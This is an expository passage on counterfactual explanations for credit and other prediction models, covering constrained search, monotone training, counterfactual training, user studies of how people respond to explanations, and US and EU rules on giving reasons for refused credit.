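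Rules can also be strict limits instead of penalties. *PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) uses census data to explain a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Age and sex stay fixed. Education can move by one level, occupation can change only along listed career moves, and weekly hours can change by 5 or 10. PACE lists the cases that obey these rules and runs each through the network, starting with single changes and then moving to combinations.

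PACE found a counterfactual for 24 per cent of 1,000 people, and all of its counterfactuals satisfied the rules. Random search without rules found one for 78 per cent, but only 3 per cent of those satisfied the rules. PACE's counterfactuals satisfy the rules by design, as Iakovets and colleagues acknowledge, so they also ran a random search restricted by the same rules. On 200 people, this search succeeded exactly as often as PACE (29.5 per cent) and changed the same number of features on average, so the gain came mainly from writing the rules down.

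A systematic search helped only after they loosened the rules to allow larger moves:

| Steps allowed in each move | Average number of permitted cases | Success with full search | Success with 80 random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 330 | 49% | 45% |
| 5 | 703 | 77% | 67% |
| 6 | 925 | 83% | 76% |

The table also shows that most people who got no answer under the strictest rules would have got one under the loosest.

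Yet PACE's rules do not encode expected directions. They equally allow a change from a master's degree to a bachelor's or the reverse, and a decrease or increase in hours. A counterfactual that raised someone's predicted income by replacing their master's degree with a bachelor's would count as fully plausible in this test.

A system can also correct wrong-direction changes after the search. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) discusses a young, overweight patient whom a diabetes model rates as high-risk. A counterfactual might reduce the patient's physical activity, which no medical expert would advise without a specific health reason. The paper recommends guardrails, which are rules that correct such a counterfactual before the patient sees it.

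Putting exercise back to its original level amounts to a reversal test, so the guardrail has to run the model again. If the predicted risk becomes high, the corrected advice no longer works, and the guardrail has found a case worth recording, in which less exercise lowers the predicted risk.

Bhattacharya and colleagues built a chatbot around a model of heart-disease risk and tested it with 34 people, 14 of whom were novices with little experience of chatbots. Between 28 and 32 participants completed each of three tasks, such as finding ways to lower a patient's risk. Experienced users scored about 19 per cent higher than novices, and 65 per cent of them checked the recommendations against charts of the patient's data, compared with 29 per cent of novices. Novices reported slightly more trust, but that difference could easily be chance. People who rarely check advice depend most on the guardrails,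 but everyone used the same system, so the study cannot show how much the guardrails helped.

### Monotone training

Restricting the model changes the decisions themselves. In monotone training, a developer chooses the direction in which the prediction may move as each feature increases, and the training procedure allows only models whose predictions never move the other way.

Gradient boosting, a common method in credit scoring, adds up many small decision trees. Suppose the predicted risk of default must never fall as debt rises. When the software considers splitting applicants at £5,000 of debt, it rejects the split if the high-debt side would get the lower risk. If the low-debt side gets 2 points of risk and the high-debt side gets 6, the software also sets a limit between them, such as 4. Later splits on other features cannot move any low-debt group above 4 or any high-debt group below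 it. The predicted risk therefore never falls as debt rises in any single tree, or in their sum. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, explains that the libraries XGBoost and LightGBM work mainly through such limits on splits and values, while CatBoost also adjusts the values after each round.

For a neural network, a developer can require every weight on the paths from debt to the risk score to be zero or positive, and use only activation functions that never decrease. This guarantees that the score never falls as debt rises, but it limits what the network can learn. A looser method adds a penalty during training wherever the score falls as debt rises. It checks only a sample of points, so the score may still fall with rising debt at other points.

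If the distance is also a sum of per-feature distances, the closest counterfactual for a monotone model contains no wrong-direction change, as proved earlier. An explainer that stops searching early or follows correlations in the data can still introduce one.

To measure the loss in accuracy, Koklev trained each model with and without constraints on the same data, using five credit datasets and three boosting libraries. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Constraints lowered AUC by between 0 and 2.9 per cent. The loss was typically below 0.2 per cent on large datasets and greatest on smaller datasets with many constrained features.

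A constraint can stop a model from learning a relationship in the wrong direction without making it learn the correct one. In the earlier example of a lender with records of approved borrowers only, 12.5 per cent of those with low debt defaulted, as did 10 per cent of those with high debt. If a model's predicted risk can't fall as debt rises, it fits these records best by predicting the overall average, 11.7 per cent, for everyone. Among all applicants, the true rates are 12.5 per cent with low debt and 22.5 per cent with high debt, so the constrained model no longer favours high debt, but its predictions still don't reflect the added risk.

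Sarathi, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactuals as Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, tested how monotone training affects counterfactuals. They trained boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints, then ran two explainers on them. These are the results for their own explainer when it could change up to three features. Coverage is the share of queries for which it found a counterfactual, and a similarity of 1 would mean no change from the query.

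| Dataset | Coverage without constraints | Coverage with constraints | Similarity without constraints | Similarity with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | 34% | 42% | 0.954 | 0.979 |
| Wine | 89% | 82% | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Employees leaving | 88% | 60% | 0.950 | 0.931 |

On the loan data, constraints improved every measure for both explainers. The wine results were mixed, and Sarathi and colleagues suspect they set some directions wrongly because they lacked knowledge of the field. The drop in coverage on the employee data may mean many original counterfactuals relied on responses that the constraints removed. None of the measures counts wrong-direction changes, so the study does not directly test the main expected benefit of constraints.

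### Counterfactual training

Another way to change the model is to use its own counterfactuals as training material. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while a network is still learning and minimise this sum:

yloss + λ_div · div + λ_adv · advloss + λ_reg · ridge

- yloss is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions.
- div compares the network's score for the desired class on real members of that class with its score on the counterfactuals. Reducing it raises the first score and lowers the second, until the counterfactuals resemble real cases.
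- advloss uses unfinished counterfactuals that have barely moved from the query, and penalises the network if such a small change alters its prediction.
- ridge keeps the scores in div from growing too large.

The λs set the weight of each term. If a feature cannot change, or can change in only one direction, div excludes any difference that would require a forbidden change. This should make the network rely less on that feature, and Altmeyer and colleagues prove this for a linear model under certain assumptions about the data.

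They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets. These are the results for the four that contain real tabular data, with age as the protected feature in the cost column:

| Dataset | Fall in average distance from real cases | Change in cost with age protected | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary training | Valid counterfactuals, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.2% (not significant) | 4% lower (not significant) | 99% | 68% |
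| California housing | 11% | 44% lower | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 18% higher | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 66% lower | 100% | 94% |

The networks also withstood adversarial attacks much better. Accuracy on ordinary test data mostly stayed the same but fell substantially on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Altmeyer and colleagues expected fewer valid counterfactuals because the training removes small, unrealistic changes that lead to the desired class.

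Counterfactual training makes a model's counterfactuals more typical, but they may still move in the wrong direction. If real approved borrowers owe more than rejected ones, the div term will push counterfactuals towards more debt. Declaring that debt can only fall removes that pressure, but the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions can still lead the network to raise approval scores as debt rises, and only monotone training rules this out.

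### Does a filter on the search hide a fault?

The main objection to restricting the search is that the model goes on making the same decisions. In the earlier example with four groups of borrowers, the model's score was

90 + debt − 2 × share used

with debt in thousands of pounds and the share of the credit limit used in tens of percentage points. Suppose an applicant needs one more point. Under Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual adds £200 of debt and lowers the share used by 4 percentage points. With a ban on extra debt, it lowers the share used by 5 points and leaves debt alone. The second version is better advice and only slightly further away (0.50 against 0.45). But the model still gives an extra point to anyone who owes £1,000 more with the same share used, and nobody who reads only the filtered counterfactuals will find out.

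*Counterfactual Training* builds on an earlier definition of this problem. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) contrasts plausible counterfactuals, which are consistent with the data, with faithful ones, which are consistent with what the model has learned about the data. In symbols, a faithful counterfactual satisfies

x′ ~ X_θ | y⁺

meaning that x′ comes from the distribution of inputs that the model, with parameters θ, associates with the desired class y⁺. The paper ranks the two properties as "Faithful first, Plausible second".

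This order makes sense for anyone judging the model. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that an explainer can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. Plausible explanations may therefore reflect only the explainer's restrictions. They conclude that developers should rely on the model, rather than the explainer, to make explanations good.

A counterfactual can be faithful in this sense, that is, typical of what the model associates with approval, and still include a rise in debt that contributed nothing to the decision. A reversal test is needed to tell whether a particular change was necessary.

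Defenders of filters can reply that a rejected applicant cannot repair the model. Borrowing more would cost interest and might leave the applicant worse off even if it brought approval. A filtered counterfactual is still true, provided the explainer checks that the model would approve the altered application. Many counterfactuals are true, and for advice it makes sense to choose one that a person can safely follow.

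This is a good argument about what to recommend to the applicant, but it doesn't justify ignoring how the model treats wrong-direction changes. The lender can run the search twice, once without restrictions to examine the model and once with them to prepare advice. If both searches find the closest counterfactual under a distance that adds up feature by feature, and banning wrong-direction changes does not increase that distance, the applicant did not need such a change. If the ban makes the counterfactual much more distant, or leaves the applicant with none, the model may be rewarding something the lender would not defend. Filtering does harm when the lender discards the unrestricted results, which is easy to do when the filter runs automatically.

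### Which constraint suits which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable constraint | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Examining or contesting a decision | None on direction; remove only changes that the model did not need | Readers may take the result as advice |
| Advising a person | Ban harmful actions and calculate their side effects separately | The advice may hide what the model rewards |
| Making decisions follow an agreed principle | Monotone training | A wrong direction becomes part of every decision |
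| Showing what approved cases look like | Relations learned from data | The result may include changes that did not help |

When a counterfactual is meant as advice, the ban on wrong-direction changes should cover only the person's actions, not their effects. In the earlier example, where extra income brings extra debt, a ban on any rise in debt would rule out a raise large enough to offset that debt. The explainer might instead recommend a smaller raise that works only if the applicant doesn't borrow more.

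Monotone training is suitable when a lender has a principle it is prepared to defend for every applicant. A lender might decide that nobody should lose a loan for owing less, even if the records show the opposite pattern, and accept a small loss of accuracy. Monotone training is less suitable for investigating what the records contain, because the constraint prevents the model from learning any pattern that contradicts it.

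### When the constraint is mistaken

Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Users' Reality*, describe an explanation as coherent if it relates to its recipient's prior beliefs. They also warn that methods based on expert knowledge depend heavily on the availability and quality of that knowledge. If an explainer can return only what experts expect, its explanations cannot help correct them when they are wrong.

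An expected direction is sometimes wrong because of a clerical error. The credit tutorial of AI Explainability 360, a software toolkit, reproduces the expected directions that accompany the HELOC data on home-equity credit, which cover 18 of the 23 features. Most are sensible, such as risk rising with the share of a credit limit in use. But the list also has risk falling as the number of accounts ever 60 days overdue rises, and likewise for the number ever 90 days overdue. This looks backwards, and it seems inconsistent with another entry, in which risk falls as the percentage of accounts with no late payments rises. If a developer copied the list into monotone training, the model could never treat an increase in either overdue count as raising an applicant's risk. If the closest counterfactual for approval changed either count, it would have to increase it.

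A direction can also be right in general but wrong for a particular group. The marketing experts who worked with Bobek and colleagues noted that percentages in a subject line, such as "Save 20%", often attract readers. Yet in the paper's example, DANCE recommended removing the percentage from the subject line of a cosmetics campaign. A domain expert explained that such promotions often get a lukewarm response in cosmetics. A rule that percentages always help would have blocked this recommendation.

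The hardest mistakes to notice come from confusing what a feature causes with what it indicates. In the example of breakfast before a blood test, a doctor could reasonably insist that eating more carbohydrate never protects against diabetes. But constraining the model to follow this rule would prevent it from adjusting the glucose reading for the meal and make its predictions less accurate. It would be better to leave the model unconstrained and only prevent the advice from recommending more carbohydrate.

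Koklev chose directions by combining economic reasoning, earlier research and evidence from the training data, and by checking that each feature's numerical order matched its meaning. That check is reliable only if the documentation is accurate. One of the five datasets was the widely used version of the German credit data, which has the coding errors described earlier.

Comparing accuracy with and without a constraint can help, since a large drop suggests that the constraint's direction may be wrong. But a correct constraint can also lower measured accuracy if the test records share the flaw it is meant to counter, as they do for the lender that only has records of approved borrowers. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing how the records were produced. Koklev left the feature unconstrained where the evidence was mixed.

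## How do people respond to such explanations, and what must they be told?

People usually find counterfactuals clear, but many are puzzled by changes that run against their expectations. How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how much it helps them. No published experiment appears to test wrong-direction changes on their own, so the evidence comes from studies of related questions. Some rejected applicants have a legal right to reasons, which limits how far a lender can alter an odd explanation to make it seem more sensible.

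### Following the advice

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested whether counterfactuals help people succeed when they apply again. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship. Each student was rated from zero to five stars in four skills. Participants chose up to four courses for the student over three semesters, and each course added one star. The aim was to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the student might otherwise be evicted and have to drop out.

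In the first experiment, some refusals came with a counterfactual, which was the nearest set of ratings that the model would have accepted. Others came with reason codes, a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most. Lenders already use similar lists. The second experiment compared reason codes with feature attributions, which also show how much each skill matters. The third compared reason codes with a pair of counterfactuals.

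The model had no information about the course timetable. In some tasks, the timetable allowed a student to follow the explanation and reapply after two semesters. In others, following it took three semesters, although a different choice of courses would have taken only two.

| Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable clashes | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1:* counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
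| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| *Experiment 2:* feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| *Experiment 3:* two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

A pair of counterfactuals significantly improved the chance of acceptance, but a single one did not. Participants given a pair still took longer when neither recommendation fitted the timetable. When one of the two fitted, they were faster than with reason codes (2.13 semesters against 2.34). The semester figures are averages over accepted applications, and the analysis of each experiment included 100 or 102 participants.

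The participants' comments help explain the delay. Most people given a counterfactual copied its list of courses, even when that meant waiting. People given reason codes more often skipped a course that came too late and chose the next most important skill. A counterfactual describes one combination that works, but it doesn't show which parts a person could replace.

An applicant whose counterfactual combines a higher income with more debt would face the same difficulty. If they can't or won't borrow, they can't tell whether the higher income alone would be enough. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test this case. Their model gave every skill a positive weight, so a lower rating never improved the result.

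People also have personal limits on how much change to a feature they will accept, and these limits are not represented in any model. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found in interviews with 43 people that they often rejected loan recommendations that exceeded these limits.

### Learning from close and typical counterfactuals

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, found that people learned less from counterfactuals that resemble real data, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In their online game, players fed a pack of aliens with five kinds of plant and tried to make the pack grow. The game had 12 rounds, and after every second round it showed players a choice that would have produced a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw only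 counterfactuals that matched a record in the training data.

Of 100 players, 74 passed the quality checks. The group with the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds. Yet the two groups gave the feedback similar ratings for usefulness and usability. They were also about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, though neither group did so reliably.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes feel more natural and are easier to take in. Another possible reason is that a counterfactual copied from a record can include changes that made no difference, which makes the important ones harder to spot.

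In the game, more of plant 2 helped only if the player also chose certain amounts of plant 4 or plant 5, so a player could see a counterfactual that made sense only as a combination. Kuhl and colleagues chose an alien setting because nobody has expectations about what aliens eat. Their result therefore bears on how people learn an unfamiliar rule, but it can't show how a loan officer would react to a counterfactual in which debt rises.

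The same researchers describe a second version of the game, with 161 players, in *For Better or Worse* (2023). This time they varied whether the feedback showed a better or a worse result than the player's own. Players who saw better results did best. In AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl says that these players did not rate their experience more highly than the others did, including those who received no explanations.

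### Counterintuitive changes in loan decisions

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the study closest to the cases of rising debt. The researchers showed 252 people a series of refused loan applications with counterfactuals for a random forest. The model's four features were the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the size and term of the loan. For questions about which change would win approval, the researchers deliberately included both intuitive and counterintuitive counterfactuals. They told participants not to rely on their own assumptions and paid a bonus for correct answers.

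Half of the participants saw a single value for each feature, and half saw a range within which the model was guaranteed to approve.

| Measure | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The advantage of ranges is large, though some of it is unsurprising because several questions were about whether a new application would succeed or which feature was nearest its limit, and the ranges showed this directly. People who were given single values often guessed that an application close to the counterfactual would succeed, which isn't always true.

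In their written answers, many people understood the proposed changes, but 69 of the 252 were confused about the reason for those values. They called some suggestions illogical, such as asking for a larger loan to get approval. A few suspected that the lender was "predatory". VanNostrand and colleagues point out that such a change may make sense, because a bank might refuse loans too small to be profitable.

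This is good evidence that accurate counterfactuals can confuse people and arouse suspicion. It doesn't show how much the counterintuitive ones reduced understanding, because the published scores combine them with the other counterfactuals. The instruction to set assumptions aside may also have made participants more accepting than real applicants would be.

### What makes people satisfied

Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, asked people to rate 30 counterfactuals, some of them deliberately incoherent. For instance, working hours and income might move in opposite directions. After excluding careless answers, Domnich had ratings from 196 people. They judged each counterfactual for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, including these:

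- *Feasibility:* the changes are realistic and practical.
- *Trust:* the changes would bring about the desired outcome.
- *Consistency:* the parts of the explanation don't contradict each other.

A linear regression on the seven qualities accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Each extra point of feasibility or trust was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with only 0.07 for consistency.

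People who found a counterfactual inconsistent also tended to find it unrealistic and to doubt that it would work. When Domnich left feasibility and trust out of the regression, the figure for consistency rose from 0.07 to 0.32, so the lower figure doesn't mean that people hardly notice contradictions. Contradictory changes may lower satisfaction by making people doubt the advice, but the ratings were collected together, so they can't establish that order.

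"Trust" here means believing that the advice would work. The ratings therefore measure how convincing a counterfactual is, not whether a model would give the altered case the desired decision.

Other studies also found differences between what people liked and what helped them. About three-quarters of the participants in each experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues preferred the alternative to reason codes, although reason codes led to faster plans when the timetable clashed. In a test of software for planning nurses' shifts, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people valued the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the software's advice or how confident they were in their decisions. In the loan study, however, people who thought they understood the model better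 also tended to answer more questions correctly.

### Explanations that contradict what people believe

*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) calls an explanation counterintuitive if its content contradicts what expert users know. It adds that such an explanation can reveal a fault that developers can then fix, so it is not necessarily a failure. But the fault will only be found and fixed this way if people take the surprising explanation seriously.

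*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) tested whether people agree with a model more often when its explanation matches their beliefs. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using only age and education. They also saw a prediction from an artificial model and the feature it supposedly relied on. The main comparison used the 70 participants who believed that both features are associated with higher income and that education matters more.

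| Prediction | Feature highlighted | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| High income for a young person with a master's degree, or the reverse | Education | 91% |
| The same predictions | Age | 84% |
| Low income for a young person with a master's degree, or the reverse | Age | 25% |
| The same predictions | Education | 22% |

"The reverse" means an older person who had only been to middle school, paired with the opposite prediction. The first two rows are the fairest comparison because their predictions are the same. Highlighting age in the second row implies that the model predicted a high income *because* the person was young, which is the opposite of what these participants expected. Highlighting age lowered agreement by a statistically significant seven percentage points. But this explanation was odd both because it highlighted the less important feature and because it reversed that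 feature's direction.

In the last two rows, participants mostly disagreed with the prediction itself. An explanation with a sensible direction then made little difference.

The experiment measured agreement with the model, not accuracy. A separate group saw the features labelled A and B, so they had little basis for judging the model. They agreed with it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who saw the real names. Knowledge of the field thus makes people more willing to disagree with a model, but they can be wrong when they do.

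*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) suggests that people judge explanations by how well they match their expectations, and calls this "explanation confirmation bias". It cites earlier research in which explanations reassured people who already held the same view, whether or not that view was correct. The researchers noticed that they too thought an explanation was good when the method highlighted the words they would have chosen.

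A reassuring explanation can lead people to trust a bad model. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants. Participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a model with a misleading explanation than with none, even though the model made the same wrong decisions in both cases.

Experts show a similar preference for models that match their knowledge. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, who had earlier written *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (1997), found that medical experts were on average more willing to use rules learned under monotonicity constraints, which were at least as accurate as the unconstrained rules. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), researchers surveyed clinicians about the directions of effect they expected and built the answers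 into a model of prostate cancer outcomes.

People may instead believe an odd counterfactual too readily and treat it as a fact about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) asked people which actions would raise someone's salary. After seeing counterfactuals for a model that predicted salaries, they gave higher estimates for several factors, including some that are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause it. Their estimates for education and employment sector did not change significantly, probably because they already thought these raised salaries. In a second experiment, telling people that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect.

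So people may reject an accurate counterfactual because it looks wrong, or accept it and draw a false conclusion about debt. To find out how often each happens, an experiment would need two true counterfactuals for the same decision that differ only in whether debt rises. It should include cases in which the extra debt was necessary to change the model's decision and cases in which it wasn't. Participants would say what the model would do, what would happen to the borrower, and what they would do themselves. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people estimated both the true value and the model's prediction, which already separates two of these questions.

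### The duty to give reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected credit applicant to specific reasons. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a creditor that uses a scoring system must disclose every principal factor that actually lowered the score, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

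However, the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. For most factors, applicants can guess whether their value was too high or too low. But if someone's score is lower because they owe too little, a notice that lists only "amount of debt" will almost certainly mislead them.

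The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that creditors must give specific reasons even if they use an algorithm too complex for them to understand. This duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies whether or not the circular remains in force.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

European law is more favourable to counterfactuals. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. A complex formula would not be enough. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, the company must disclose it to the court or data protection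 authority, which weighs its interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, quote the most relevant passage of the judgment, where the Court says that an explanation can be clear enough if it tells people how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. A counterfactual gives this information, but the Court did not require counterfactuals or say which of the many possible variations a company should choose.

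Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Günther and colleagues give a refused loan applicant as an example of someone who may be able to use it.

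Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, which could affect when lenders have to comply in practice.

### Could a filter hide a reason the law requires?

No court or regulator is known to have ruled on explainers that remove wrong-direction changes, so what follows is analysis and not settled law.

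The earlier model, fitted to four groups of borrowers, starts from 90 points, adds one for each £1,000 of debt and subtracts two for every 10 per cent of the credit limit in use. If approval requires 86 points, an applicant who owes £1,000 and uses 30 per cent of their limit falls one point short, with 85. Applicants who only just get approved owe £4,000 on average and use 40 per cent of their limit.

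| | Applicant | Just approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from debt | +1 | +4 | −3 |
| Points from share used | −6 | −8 | +2 |
| Total score | 85 | 86 | −1 |

The commentary to Regulation B lets lenders identify reasons for refusal by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who were barely approved. By this method, the only reason for refusing this applicant is that they have too little debt. An explainer that is barred from suggesting extra debt would return a counterfactual in which the applicant uses a smaller share of the credit limit, although the applicant already scored better on that factor than the people who were barely approved. If the lender used that counterfactual as its statement of reasons, the statement would omit the principal reason.

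Even without the filter, the search would change only the share used if distance is the sum of absolute changes in these units, because changing that share gains more points per unit. A counterfactual describes a change that would be enough to reverse the decision, but Regulation B requires lenders to state what lowered the score. A lender therefore needs a separate method for choosing its reasons, with or without a filter.

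The filtered counterfactual may not satisfy the EU judgment, even though it describes a variation that would have changed the result. People also need the explanation to challenge a decision, and someone who never learns that the model rewards debt can't object to it. That person may not have received the principles "actually applied". Under Article 86, the case against filtering would depend on whether the treatment of debt was a main element of the decision.

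Removing an unneeded change is different, because it was never a reason for the refusal. The reversal test can therefore help a lender decide which changes to leave out. The lender can't choose the legal reasons from this test alone, because a factor may have lowered the score without appearing in the counterfactual.

### What to tell the applicant

The applicant in this example needs to know why the model refused them and what they can do about it. The model took off points for low debt, but with their present limit of about £3,333, they would raise their score by repaying debt. Repaying £200 would reduce the share of the limit used to 24 per cent and raise the score from 85 to 86, enough for approval. Borrowing another £1,000 would use a further 30 per cent of the limit and cut the score to 80.

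A useful notice could read: "Our model gave you fewer points than most approved applicants because you owe less. This is not advice to borrow, and borrowing more on your current limit would lower your score. If you repaid £200 and nothing else changed, we would approve you." The lender should check the last sentence by running the model on the applicant's full record, with the debt and every feature that depends on it updated.

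The user studies suggest some additions to the explanation. A range would tell the applicant how much they could safely repay, and a second option would help if the first didn't suit them. A ranked list of reasons could help them adapt the advice to circumstances the lender doesn't know about. If the lender knows why the model responds as it does, a sentence of justification would answer the question that participants in the loan study asked most often when they were confused. If the lender doesn't know, it should say so, because a plausible story could lead applicants to trust the model more than they should.

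Nobody has tested a notice that combines all this, and applicants may not read a long one. A lender could test several versions on real applicants to see whether they can predict how the model responds to more debt, and whether they still think they should borrow.
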